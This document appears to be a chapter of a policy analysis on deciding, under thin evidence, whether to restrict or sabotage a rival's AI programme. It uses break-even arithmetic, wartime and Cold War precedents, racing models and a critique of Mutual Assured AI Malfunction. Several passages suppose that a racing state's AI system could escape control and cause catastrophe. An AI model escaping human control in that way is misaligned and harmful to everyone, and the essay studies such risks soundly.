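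An expiry date can weaken a ban. A Chinese developer that expects a ban to end in six months may postpone its next large training run, or rent more computing power in advance, which reduces r. The ban has to last long enough to slow the developer and to produce evidence. The rule also has to require someone to record which customers lost access and what they did next. Otherwise, even if it runs for two years, the minister will be no better informed when it expires.

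### When nobody can supply the numbers

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that no one knows p or L. There have been no earlier races to superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Friedman uses the term "agnostics" for people who reject such probabilities as too unreliable, and quotes James Mattis, later the defense secretary, who wrote that it was "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action.

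Taken literally, this proves too much. If nobody can judge whether a measure is likely to do more good than harm, nobody can judge that leaving it alone is better, and the minister might as well toss a coin. Friedman also accepts that a weaker version is more plausible, in which analysts can judge probabilities only roughly. Rough judgements are often enough to compare with a break-even figure. Suppose the harm might be anything from $100 billion to $1,000 billion, and the ban averts a quarter of it. The break-even probability then lies between 40 and 4 per cent. A minister who thinks the threat more likely than not can issue the ban, and one who thinks it a one-in-a-hundred chance can refuse, and neither needs an exact figure. Between 4 and 40 per cent the range doesn't settle the matter, and the analyst should say so. (If somebody sets the harm high enough, almost any probability will pass,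 which is a difficulty of its own.)

Another reply is to choose a measure that does tolerably well in many possible futures instead of looking for the likeliest one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments usually rank threats by likelihood and prepare for those at the top, which fails when nobody can rank them. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

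A *robust choice* gives acceptable results across a wide range of scenarios. The figures below, in billions of dollars, compare doing nothing with the full rental ban from the earlier example and a ban on large rentals. The ban on large rentals costs $2 billion and averts half as much harm as the full ban.

| Scenario | Full ban | Ban on large rentals only |
|---|---|---|
| Threat 30%, rentals matter a lot | +50 | +28 |
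| Threat 30%, rentals matter little | −4 | +1 |
| Threat 5%, rentals matter a lot | 0 | +3 |
| Threat 5%, rentals matter little | −9 | −1.5 |

Which ban is more robust depends on the rule used to judge robustness. The narrower ban does better than doing nothing in three of the four scenarios and never loses more than 1.5, so it looks robust by that standard. Some planners instead judge robustness by *regret*, the gap between what a choice delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same scenario. The narrower ban's greatest regret is 22, in the top row, while the full ban's is only 9, in the bottom row, so a minister who wants to keep regret small would choose the full ban. The choice of rule is partly a choice of values, so an analyst who calls a measure robust has to say which rule they used.

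Sometimes different decision rules lead to the same recommendation, and the minister need not choose between them. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as mobilising institutions or containing a dangerous model, against a set of imagined AI crises. They then applied several decision rules, including one that favoured anything helpful and unlikely to backfire and one that counted only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking is weak evidence. The pilot also concerned crisis response, where better coordination rarely does harm. Measures against a rival usually harm someone, so the rules will lead to the same recommendation less often.

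A government can also agree in advance on *triggers*, observable events that would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues give two examples that would force anyone planning for slow progress to think again: AI systems finishing weeks-long software projects on their own, and AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. For the rental rule, a trigger might be a Chinese model turning a browser flaw into the most serious kind of attack, which Kimi K3 could not do in July.

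Triggers are less decisive than they sound. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating them as automatic trip wires, because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments may argue about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, until it is too late to act together. Chinese companies would also learn from a published threshold how far they could go.

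A trigger is therefore more useful if it requires officials to decide than if it automatically imposes a measure. The agreement should specify the test, who runs it, what result activates the trigger, which officials must then meet, and when they must decide. It should also include triggers for relaxing a measure. For example, if Huawei had large numbers of unsold AI chips, officials ought to reconsider whether keeping Nvidia out of China was helping Huawei.

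### From uncertainty to preparation

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI research, which could mean deliberately slowing it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case in a report the next month. The report's reasoning is a good example of how to get from uncertainty to a recommendation.

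The institute finds real evidence that AI companies are automating more of their own research. It finds much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be, and says only that it cannot rule the dangers out. It adds that if the dangers did appear suddenly, frightened politicians might impose something crude, such as a ban on data centres. A better response would take careful preparation, so the institute recommends that the government prepare now and slow research only if it crosses thresholds that experts have set in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues admit in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides".

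Every preparatory measure has to meet five tests. It should:

- aim only at AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never comes;
- not penalise more cautious companies and countries;
- not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

Cheap measures can make sense even when p is highly uncertain, because a low cost reduces the break-even probability. But a low cost isn't enough by itself. A programme that costs $200 million and averts 1 per cent of a $400 billion harm breaks even only if p is at least 5 per cent. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe, while the losses, such as research that nobody pursued, are hard to see. They recommend prioritising measures that would be useful however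 fast AI advances, such as expert staff and the ability to test models, and stating openly which other measures depend on rapid progress.

Of the institute's 23 recommendations, the ones on intelligence meet its tests best. It wants American agencies to collect more intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and chip companies, and to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute, much as they track nuclear material. Better intelligence would improve estimates of both p and r, and would be useful whether or not AI research becomes automated.

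The recommendations for slowing China meet the tests less well. The institute wants to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools and help American companies stop distillation. Chip controls affect every Chinese user, including hospitals and video apps, rather than only dangerous research. China's restrictions on rare earths show that the controls can also be expensive even if the danger never comes. They may still be worth it, but they need their own break-even calculation because the argument for inexpensive preparation does not justify them.

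The institute's estimates show how hard that calculation would be. The institute says tighter controls could widen the American lead in compute from about 10 times to well over 100, adding several months to an eight-month lead in models. That is plausible, because the rough formula relating compute to lag, scaled down to fit what happened in 2026, gives between seven and eight months for a tenfold change. The institute expects action against distillation to add about seven more months, based on an estimate from American industry, which competes with the Chinese developers. Public evidence does not establish how much distillation has helped, so the effect of stopping it could range from very little to almost doubling the present lead.

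### What the advice can say

The form of the advice should change as the evidence weakens. In the examples below, a policy analyst is advising on rented chips:

| Form of advice | When the evidence supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The measure pays across the whole plausible range of threats and effects | "Make cloud companies report large rentals to Chinese firms." |
| Recommend with conditions | The measure pays across most of the range, and the government can find out about the rest and withdraw in time | "Restrict large rentals for two years. Let the rule lapse unless the bureau can show that Chinese firms have not replaced the chips." |
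| Lay out options | The answer changes within the range, and no study will settle it in time, or it depends on how the minister weighs the harms | "A full ban is better if Chinese firms train their best models abroad. A narrower one is better if they mostly serve users there." |
| Ask for collection | The answer changes within the range, a study could settle it, and delay costs little | "Count the rentals in the licence applications by the end of March, then decide whether to lower the threshold." |

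An intelligence analyst may use only the last two forms, since the others endorse a policy. A policy analyst can use all four in one paper, because the evidence may be good enough to recommend a reporting duty but not a full ban. "Recommend" also covers advising against a measure if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits across the whole range.

Analysts may be tempted to request more collection because they are unlikely to be blamed for wanting more facts. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) drew on nearly 400 declassified American estimates to argue that analysts' methods too often try to eliminate uncertainty when the job is to assess it. An analyst who requests collection should specify what to collect, by what date, what policy applies until then, and which findings would lead to which decision. If no possible finding would change the decision, the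 analyst should withdraw the request and give advice.

Too much caution also does harm. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that when experts are too hesitant, other people's overstated claims displace their knowledge. If the evidence clearly favours one of four options, an analyst who presents all four evenly and recommends none makes it easier for a confident lobbyist to sway the minister.

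The arithmetic also leaves out an objection that Friedman and Zeckhauser describe. Many people think it wrong to harm others without reliable evidence, even when the expected benefits outweigh the harm, just as a jury should not convict someone merely because people of that sort are often guilty. Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing al-Kibar. His policy required an imminent threat, and his CIA director, Michael Hayden, had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. A reporting duty for cloud companies hurts few people, so a favourable calculation from rough estimates may justify it. If a measure would put a Malaysian company out of business, or kill someone, the minister should also ask how much of the estimate comes from evidence about this particular rival and how much from the analysts' prior beliefs.

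## Acting on the worst case

Some ministers will feel that this arithmetic misses the point. If a rival could use superintelligent AI to dominate every other country permanently, even a small chance of that seems to outweigh lost chip sales and the Malaysian government's anger. And if proof will arrive only once the rival is too far ahead to stop, waiting for it seems to make no sense. These are the two strongest arguments for acting on thin evidence, and governments have acted on versions of both.

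### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. Nobody knew whether they had offered to help him get a bomb. The journalist Ron Suskind read his book's account of Cheney's reaction aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

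Cheney was right that a small chance of a very large harm can justify action. The break-even formula implies the same, and ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes that even a probability below 1 per cent can justify some kind of action. His mistake was to treat the small chance as a certainty. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and would avert a quarter of a harm of $10,000 billion. If the chance of the harm is 1 per cent, the measure prevents $25 billion of damage on average, so it isn't worth the money. An official who treats 1 per cent as 100 per cent will expect it to prevent $2,500 billion and go ahead.

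The doctrine also leaves out the harm that the response may do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *substitute risks* for hazards that a precaution creates or increases. Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed Sunstein's book for the London Review of Books in 2008, gave Iraq as an example. Many officials sincerely thought there was a fair chance that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons, and under Cheney's doctrine that was enough to justify acting. The invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths.

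Someone might answer that permanent domination by a rival would be so bad that ordinary costs hardly matter. But other disasters could be just as bad. Slowing a rival's AI programme might start a war between nuclear powers. It might also frighten the rival into skipping safety work to catch up, and so into losing control of a system that then harms everyone. Let q be the chance that the measure causes a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The size of the harm is then the same on both sides and cancels out. If ordinary costs are too small to matter, the measure is worthwhile only if

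p × r > q

Suppose a rival's programme carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a measure averts a quarter of it. The measure reduces the overall risk only if q, the chance of catastrophe it adds, is below 0.25 per cent. No analyst can tell whether a chip rule adds 0.1 or 0.4 per cent. Assuming a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't settle the case for action, because the answer then depends on how much risk the measure averts and how much it adds, and nobody knows either of these tiny probabilities.

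Defenders of precaution can reply that the two dangers are not equally speculative. The rival's programme exists and is growing, while the idea that a licence requirement will start a nuclear war is little more than a guess. This reply is good for mild measures but poor for bombing a data centre, where retaliation is an obvious possibility. Another reply is that the doctrine makes sense as a rule about what to investigate. The CIA should look into a 1 per cent chance of an al-Qaeda bomb as hard as if the bomb were certain, because looking costs little. That seems right, but Cheney reportedly added "It's not about our analysis", so he evidently meant more.

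### When proof comes too late

Barnett (2026) makes the argument about timing carefully in *The Closing Window*, which lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards, so governments can control training far more easily than use. Barnett thinks there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

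The evidence that the window is closing is fairly good. Chips are spreading to more countries, and companies keep publishing ways to train a model across distant sites. But Barnett recommends only modest measures, which he says explicitly are not a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to the Chinese government.

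A small example suggests why cheap preparation follows more readily than drastic action. Suppose a government will learn within two years whether a rival's programme threatens $400 billion of harm. A drastic measure that costs $100 billion would prevent all of it. Preparation that costs $2 billion would keep that measure available until the government knows. If p is the chance that the threat is real, the expected gains in billions of dollars are

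drastic action now: 400p − 100
prepare, then decide: p × (400 − 100) − 2 = 300p − 2

Preparing is better unless p is above 98 per cent. If preparation has only an even chance of keeping the measure available, it is still better if p is below 39 per cent.

Advocates of early action will say that no clear warning may come in those two years, and Barnett's own argument partly supports them. In that case preparation gains nothing, and the government has to choose between acting now and never acting. Even then, acting now is the better choice only if p is above 25 per cent, and a closing window does not make the threat more likely.

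Barnett also writes about restraining every country's AI, including America's. A government that slows its rival while speeding up its own laboratories brings dangerous models closer, which is one of the things he fears. Some measures against China could work against his advice. He would like small buyers to rent computing power in large data centres, where governments can track the chips, rather than own chips. The November rental rule could push Chinese firms towards hardware inside China that American officials find much harder to count.

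A more alarming version of the argument says that a short lead could soon become permanent, because AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes Dario Amodei's suggestion that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". To get from there to a measure against China, an analyst needs five premises:

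1. AI systems will soon do most AI research.
2. Faster research will widen the leader's advantage, and a shortage of chips or experiments will not hold it back.
3. The follower will not be able to copy or steal enough to keep up.
4. The leader will be able to turn the advantage into lasting power before others respond.
5. A measure taken now will change who leads when this happens.

The evidence for the first premise is real and growing. The third is more doubtful, given how closely Chinese developers followed American ones in 2026 with a fraction of the chips. The fourth rests almost entirely on theory. The fifth is doubtful for any measure that delays China by a few weeks, since so short a delay would matter only in a very close race. An analyst who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gets about a 17 per cent chance that all five are true. That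 is high enough to deserve serious preparation, but the people who make this argument often sound much more certain.

### The German atomic bomb

The Allied fear of a Nazi atomic bomb is the example that makes worst-case reasoning look most sensible. In December 1938 scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists around the world soon realised that a bomb might be possible. For the next six years Allied governments had to judge a German programme they could barely see.

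| Year | What the Allies knew or believed | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Germans had discovered fission; Albert Einstein signed a warning to President Roosevelt | The army began secret research |
| 1940 | Germany had seized the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, and was increasing production | Physicists saw that a reactor could make material for a bomb |
| 1941 | A bomb looked feasible, and Roosevelt approved an American programme | Research continued on a small scale |
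| 1942 | American scientists feared German bombs within a year | Leaders decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war |
| 1943 | By December the British thought the German project was going nowhere | Physicists were still trying to build a reactor |
| 1944 | American leaders thought a German bomb unlikely; in November investigators concluded that there wasn't one | There was still no working reactor |
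| 1945 | Allied troops found one unfinished experimental reactor | Germany surrendered in May |

American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as capable and well informed as his own.

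That assumption was correct. The historian Mark Walker explains in PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005) that American and German scientists told their governments much the same thing, that a bomb was possible but would take a couple of years. The Americans expected a long war and went ahead. The Germans believed they would either win quickly or lose, so a bomb would be no use to them. Compton was right about Germany's capabilities but wrong about its intentions, for which he had no evidence. His fear also helped him argue for more money for his own project, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine.

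The British were better informed. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 the British knew the Norwegian heavy water was going to just two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, and didn't tell the Americans. If so, they had a useful hint that the project was small, but a serious bomb programme might also have started in a physics institute. By the end of 1943 they had much more evidence. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, Paul Rosbaud. They could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and they saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would need.

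General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he had repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and he wrote that these "must be explained away before we can safely disregard" the danger. Groves was right that failing to see a project doesn't prove that there isn't one. It is still evidence, though. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance in early 1943 that Germany had a full-scale bomb programme, and an 80 per cent chance that Allied spies and aircraft would notice such a programme within a year. If they noticed nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent:

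0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Groves was building enormous factories himself, so he had good reason to think a German programme would be noticeable. By his standard, almost nothing short of capturing the German laboratories could have changed the policy.

### The attacks on heavy water

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows down neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on ordinary uranium and produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The main source was a plant at Vemork, in southern Norway. The Allies tried to cut off the supply four times:

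| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | British engineers flew in by glider | The gliders crashed, and 41 men died |
| February 1943 | Nine Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment | Germany lost 500 kg of heavy water, but the plant was working again within months |
| November 1943 | About 140 American bombers attacked | Many people died, and Germany gave up production there |
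| February 1944 | Saboteurs sank a ferry that was carrying the remaining stock | Fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died |

The bloodshed was foreseeable. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who worked with British intelligence, had warned that bombs would kill many civilians and probably miss the essential equipment, which was in the basement of a huge steel and stone building (National Geographic, 2016). *The Heroes of Telemark*, a history by the plant's owner, Norsk Hydro, says the raid totally destroyed the power station and the electrolysis plant, while PBS says the heavy-water equipment survived. Either way, the Germans decided to move what was left to Germany.

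The saboteurs knew that sinking the ferry would probably kill their friends and neighbours. They told London that they doubted "whether the effect of the operation is worth the reprisals", said they could not judge its importance themselves, and asked for an answer that evening. London replied that it was "very important to destroy the heavy water" and gave no reason. According to PBS, the Allied command feared that even this uneven stock could help Germany make a bomb, and accepted that Norwegians would probably die.

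Suppose a German atomic bomb would have killed 100,000 people in London. Counting only lives and ignoring reprisals, sinking the ferry was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a bomb by more than 18 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,500. That threshold is very low, which is why worst-case arguments are so hard to resist. Whether the attack met it depends on how much the cargo would have helped Germany build a bomb. Most of the barrels held very dilute heavy water, and the whole cargo contained about half a ton of the pure substance. One reactor needed about five tons, and a bomb would have needed the plutonium from ten or more reactors. Germany would have had to build all of this under heavy bombing before it lost the war.

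London may not have known how dilute the cargo was. But British analysts had concluded two months earlier that the German project was making no real progress, and London's reply didn't mention this conclusion. The commando raid of February 1943 was clearly reasonable, since Germany was then seeking a tenfold increase in heavy-water production and the commandos killed nobody. Sinking the ferry is much harder to defend, though not impossible.

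Defenders of the sabotage reply, first, that nobody could take chances with Hitler. The physicist Dave Wark, who analysed a barrel that divers had raised from the wreck, asked what else anyone could do if there was any chance of a Nazi bomb. Their other main reply is that the attacks worked. Kurt Diebner, who had worked on the German project for the army, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason it never got a reactor running. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts more of the blame on poor coordination and a lack of support. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the delay may well have prevented a German victory. The attacks probably did delay a reactor, but they are unlikely to have changed the outcome of the war, since Germany had decided in 1942 not to try for a bomb while it lasted.

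Late in the war, the Allies sent Alsos, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe behind the advancing troops. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany did not have an atomic bomb and probably would not get one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when Alsos found the Germans' experimental reactor in a cave under a church in the town of Haigerloch. The Germans had never got it to work.

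Given what the Allies knew in 1942, it was reasonable to start a bomb programme and to attack Germany's heavy water supply. Even Belfield (2022), who argues in *Are you really in a race?* that the race was a mistake, thinks the scientists were arguably right to join it at the time. The Allies went wrong by hardly changing the policy as the evidence improved. In June 1944 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, was already describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense, yet work on the bomb continued. When it became clear late that year that Germany had no bomb, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos.

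The Allies were also already at war with Germany, so attacking the Norwegian factory at Vemork could not start one. In the earlier formula, q was close to zero. A minister who cites Vemork as a precedent for acting against China in peacetime leaves out the main reason the risk was acceptable.

### The missile gap

Acting on the worst case did more harm during the missile gap, when the two sides were at peace. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union was going to take the lead in missiles. By 1958, according to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as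 early as 1959. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

In 1961 satellite pictures showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Ellsberg remembered the new figure as four, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers. Both figures were a small fraction of what the agencies had predicted. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

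The low missile count showed that the estimate had been wrong about Soviet intentions as well as numbers. Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, but it had three years in which it could have built the missiles to do so and didn't.

The Army and Navy had dissented with lower estimates, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says officials sidelined them and kept information about actual Soviet forces secret for years. The Air Force, whose estimates were among the highest, also stood to gain new missiles and bombers. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That is probably an overestimate, since the United States was already testing ICBMs in June 1957, before Sputnik. The alarm more plausibly affected how many it built and how fast.

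### How estimates feed a race

Countries can make a mistaken estimate of a rival come true by acting on it. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of some weapon, and each wants to match the other but overestimates the other's stock by 20 per cent. Both build up to 120, then to 144, then to 173, and after four rounds each has more than 200. Neither country notices a mistake, because each predicted that the other would have 120 units, and a year later the other does. The analysts on both sides look prudent, even though their estimates caused the growth they were warning about.

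Secrecy makes acting on the worst case more dangerous. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had closed the American programme, but Soviet analysts took the lack of visible evidence as a sign that it was well hidden.

Underestimating a rival is also dangerous. In the 1940s American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the war. When readers objected that Belfield had chosen cases that suited his argument, he agreed that he had not shown that overestimates are more common than underestimates. Nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

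The record on Chinese AI is mixed in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse says that Western observers have tended to overestimate China, and points to the panic over DeepSeek's R1, a model that analysts could have predicted from existing trends. But observers have also underestimated Huawei's chip output and Kimi K3. An analyst therefore has no good reason to correct every estimate of China in the same direction.

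Incentives are easier to correct. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any government project to build advanced AI separate the people who track rivals from the people who build the systems, because builders who want to go faster benefit from exaggerated reports of a rival's progress.

Game theory suggests that better intelligence does not always calm a race, and that its effect depends on what it shows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race to superintelligence or pause and put safety first. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale.

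Take two evenly matched states, and suppose that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each still has an even chance of winning in the end, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, and the technology is fairly predictable, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82 per cent:

value of racing = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

In the predictable case, racing is worth less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 0.8. A mutual pause therefore makes sense over a wider range of C when the technology is uncertain, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win. But the pause may still depend on trust. If the other state is racing, pausing alone makes sense only when C is above about 8.9 in the predictable case, or 2.2 in the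 uncertain one.

The model deals with uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that an analyst's uncertainty about how far ahead China is would have the same effect. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure is the paper's own reading of expert surveys. The model is still useful as a warning. Earlier work that the paper builds on found that states take more risks when they know too much about a rival's progress. Learning in 1942 that Germany had no serious bomb programme would have eased the pressure to hurry, but learning that it was a month behind would have increased it.

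### A Chinese analyst with the same evidence

An analyst in Beijing who had to advise on slowing the American AI programme would know that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that their best models are months ahead. At least one American company has kept its strongest model from the public. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. A former national security adviser has said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and the president has a task force to ensure that the country leads in superintelligence.

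The analyst in Beijing can find all this in public documents. It is better evidence that Washington wants a decisive lead than Washington has that Beijing wants one. If a 1 per cent chance of permanent domination justifies drastic action, and if proof will come too late, this analyst should recommend drastic action against American laboratories. An American official who would not accept that recommendation as responsible has to explain what makes the American case different.

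One possible answer is that an American lead would be less dangerous than a Chinese one, because American leaders face elections, courts and a free press. Many people find this convincing, and it is a legitimate reason to treat the two cases differently. The German case supports it to some extent. A German analyst who suspected an American bomb programme in 1943 would have been right, and would have had stronger grounds for sabotage than the Allies had at Vemork. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the Allies were wrong to attack, because it mattered which side got the bomb. But a judgement about the two governments is no reason to accept weaker evidence about what China is doing or whether a measure would work.

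The comparison also helps to predict what Beijing will do. Chinese officials probably won't agree that an American lead is benign. If American policy is to act on a 1 per cent chance, an analyst should expect China to adopt a similar rule once it notices, and should count that among the measure's drawbacks. The drawback is small for measures such as guarding models against theft or keeping better track of advanced chips, because neither country has much reason to fear the other doing the same. But if both are ready to sabotage laboratories on a 1 per cent chance, each has a reason to strike first.

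## Sabotage and other coercive measures

A government cannot undo an air strike the way it can withdraw a chip rule. Sabotage and bombing may also kill people, and the rival may mistake either for the start of a war. For example, engineers who find an intruder in a data centre's power controls cannot tell whether the aim is to spy, delay a training run or prepare for a missile strike.

The risk of war can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a sabotage operation costs $1 billion and would avert a quarter of a $400 billion harm. Its break-even probability is 1 per cent, which makes it look like a bargain. Now add a chance q that the operation starts a war costing $10,000 billion:

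break-even probability = (1 + 10,000q) / (0.25 × 400)

If q is 0.1 per cent, the threat has to be at least 11 per cent likely. If q is 1 per cent, the required likelihood is 101 per cent, so the operation is never worthwhile. An adviser who cannot tell whether q is 0.1 or 1 per cent has no basis for recommending the operation, however good the evidence of the threat.

Fewer people can also criticise a secret measure. Cloud companies, host governments and lawyers could read the November rental rule and look for faults in it. For a covert operation, an American president must sign a written approval and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight members of Congress. The officials who planned the operation often also estimate its effect.

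### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to build superintelligence alone because it expects its rivals to make the project fail, by covert interference at first and by physical attack if that doesn't work.

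For the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance, rivals must be able to detect the bid and disable it without starting a war. They must also think it is worth stopping. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing general AI suggests that many in Beijing don't expect this yet. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether either country could get that far ahead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that automated research could turn a short lead into a lasting one. They add that spies and cyber forces routinely prepare for such dangers.

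### Seeing the bid

Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to watch for an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so a rival would have time to act. Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM with two colleagues in 2025 and returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's programme good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

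MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why the threshold is so hard to find. A laboratory can hand its research over to AI systems gradually, so no single step looks like a violation. A model trained to write better software also becomes more useful for AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. The line was already blurred by 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) described AI coding agents as having a crucial role in building new AI systems.

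The authors reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyber attack on critical infrastructure, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a laboratory that automates the last tenth of its research may look the same from outside as it did the month before.

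False alarms would therefore be common. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies recognise 80 per cent of real bids, and they wrongly report a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. In 100 such years there would be 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten would concern an ordinary project. Even if neither country ever made a bid, ten years of watching each other would very probably produce at least one false alarm:

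1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect them.

### Disabling the project

AI projects are easy to disrupt but much harder to stop. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Developers who discover interference with a training run can also return to the last good copy of the model.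 In war games described in MIRI's analysis, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja think that is enough to make the threat useful, because a state that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protection. It is less clear that the threat would deter, because a government that believes it is racing for permanent dominance, or to escape someone else's, will probably accept a delay of several months.

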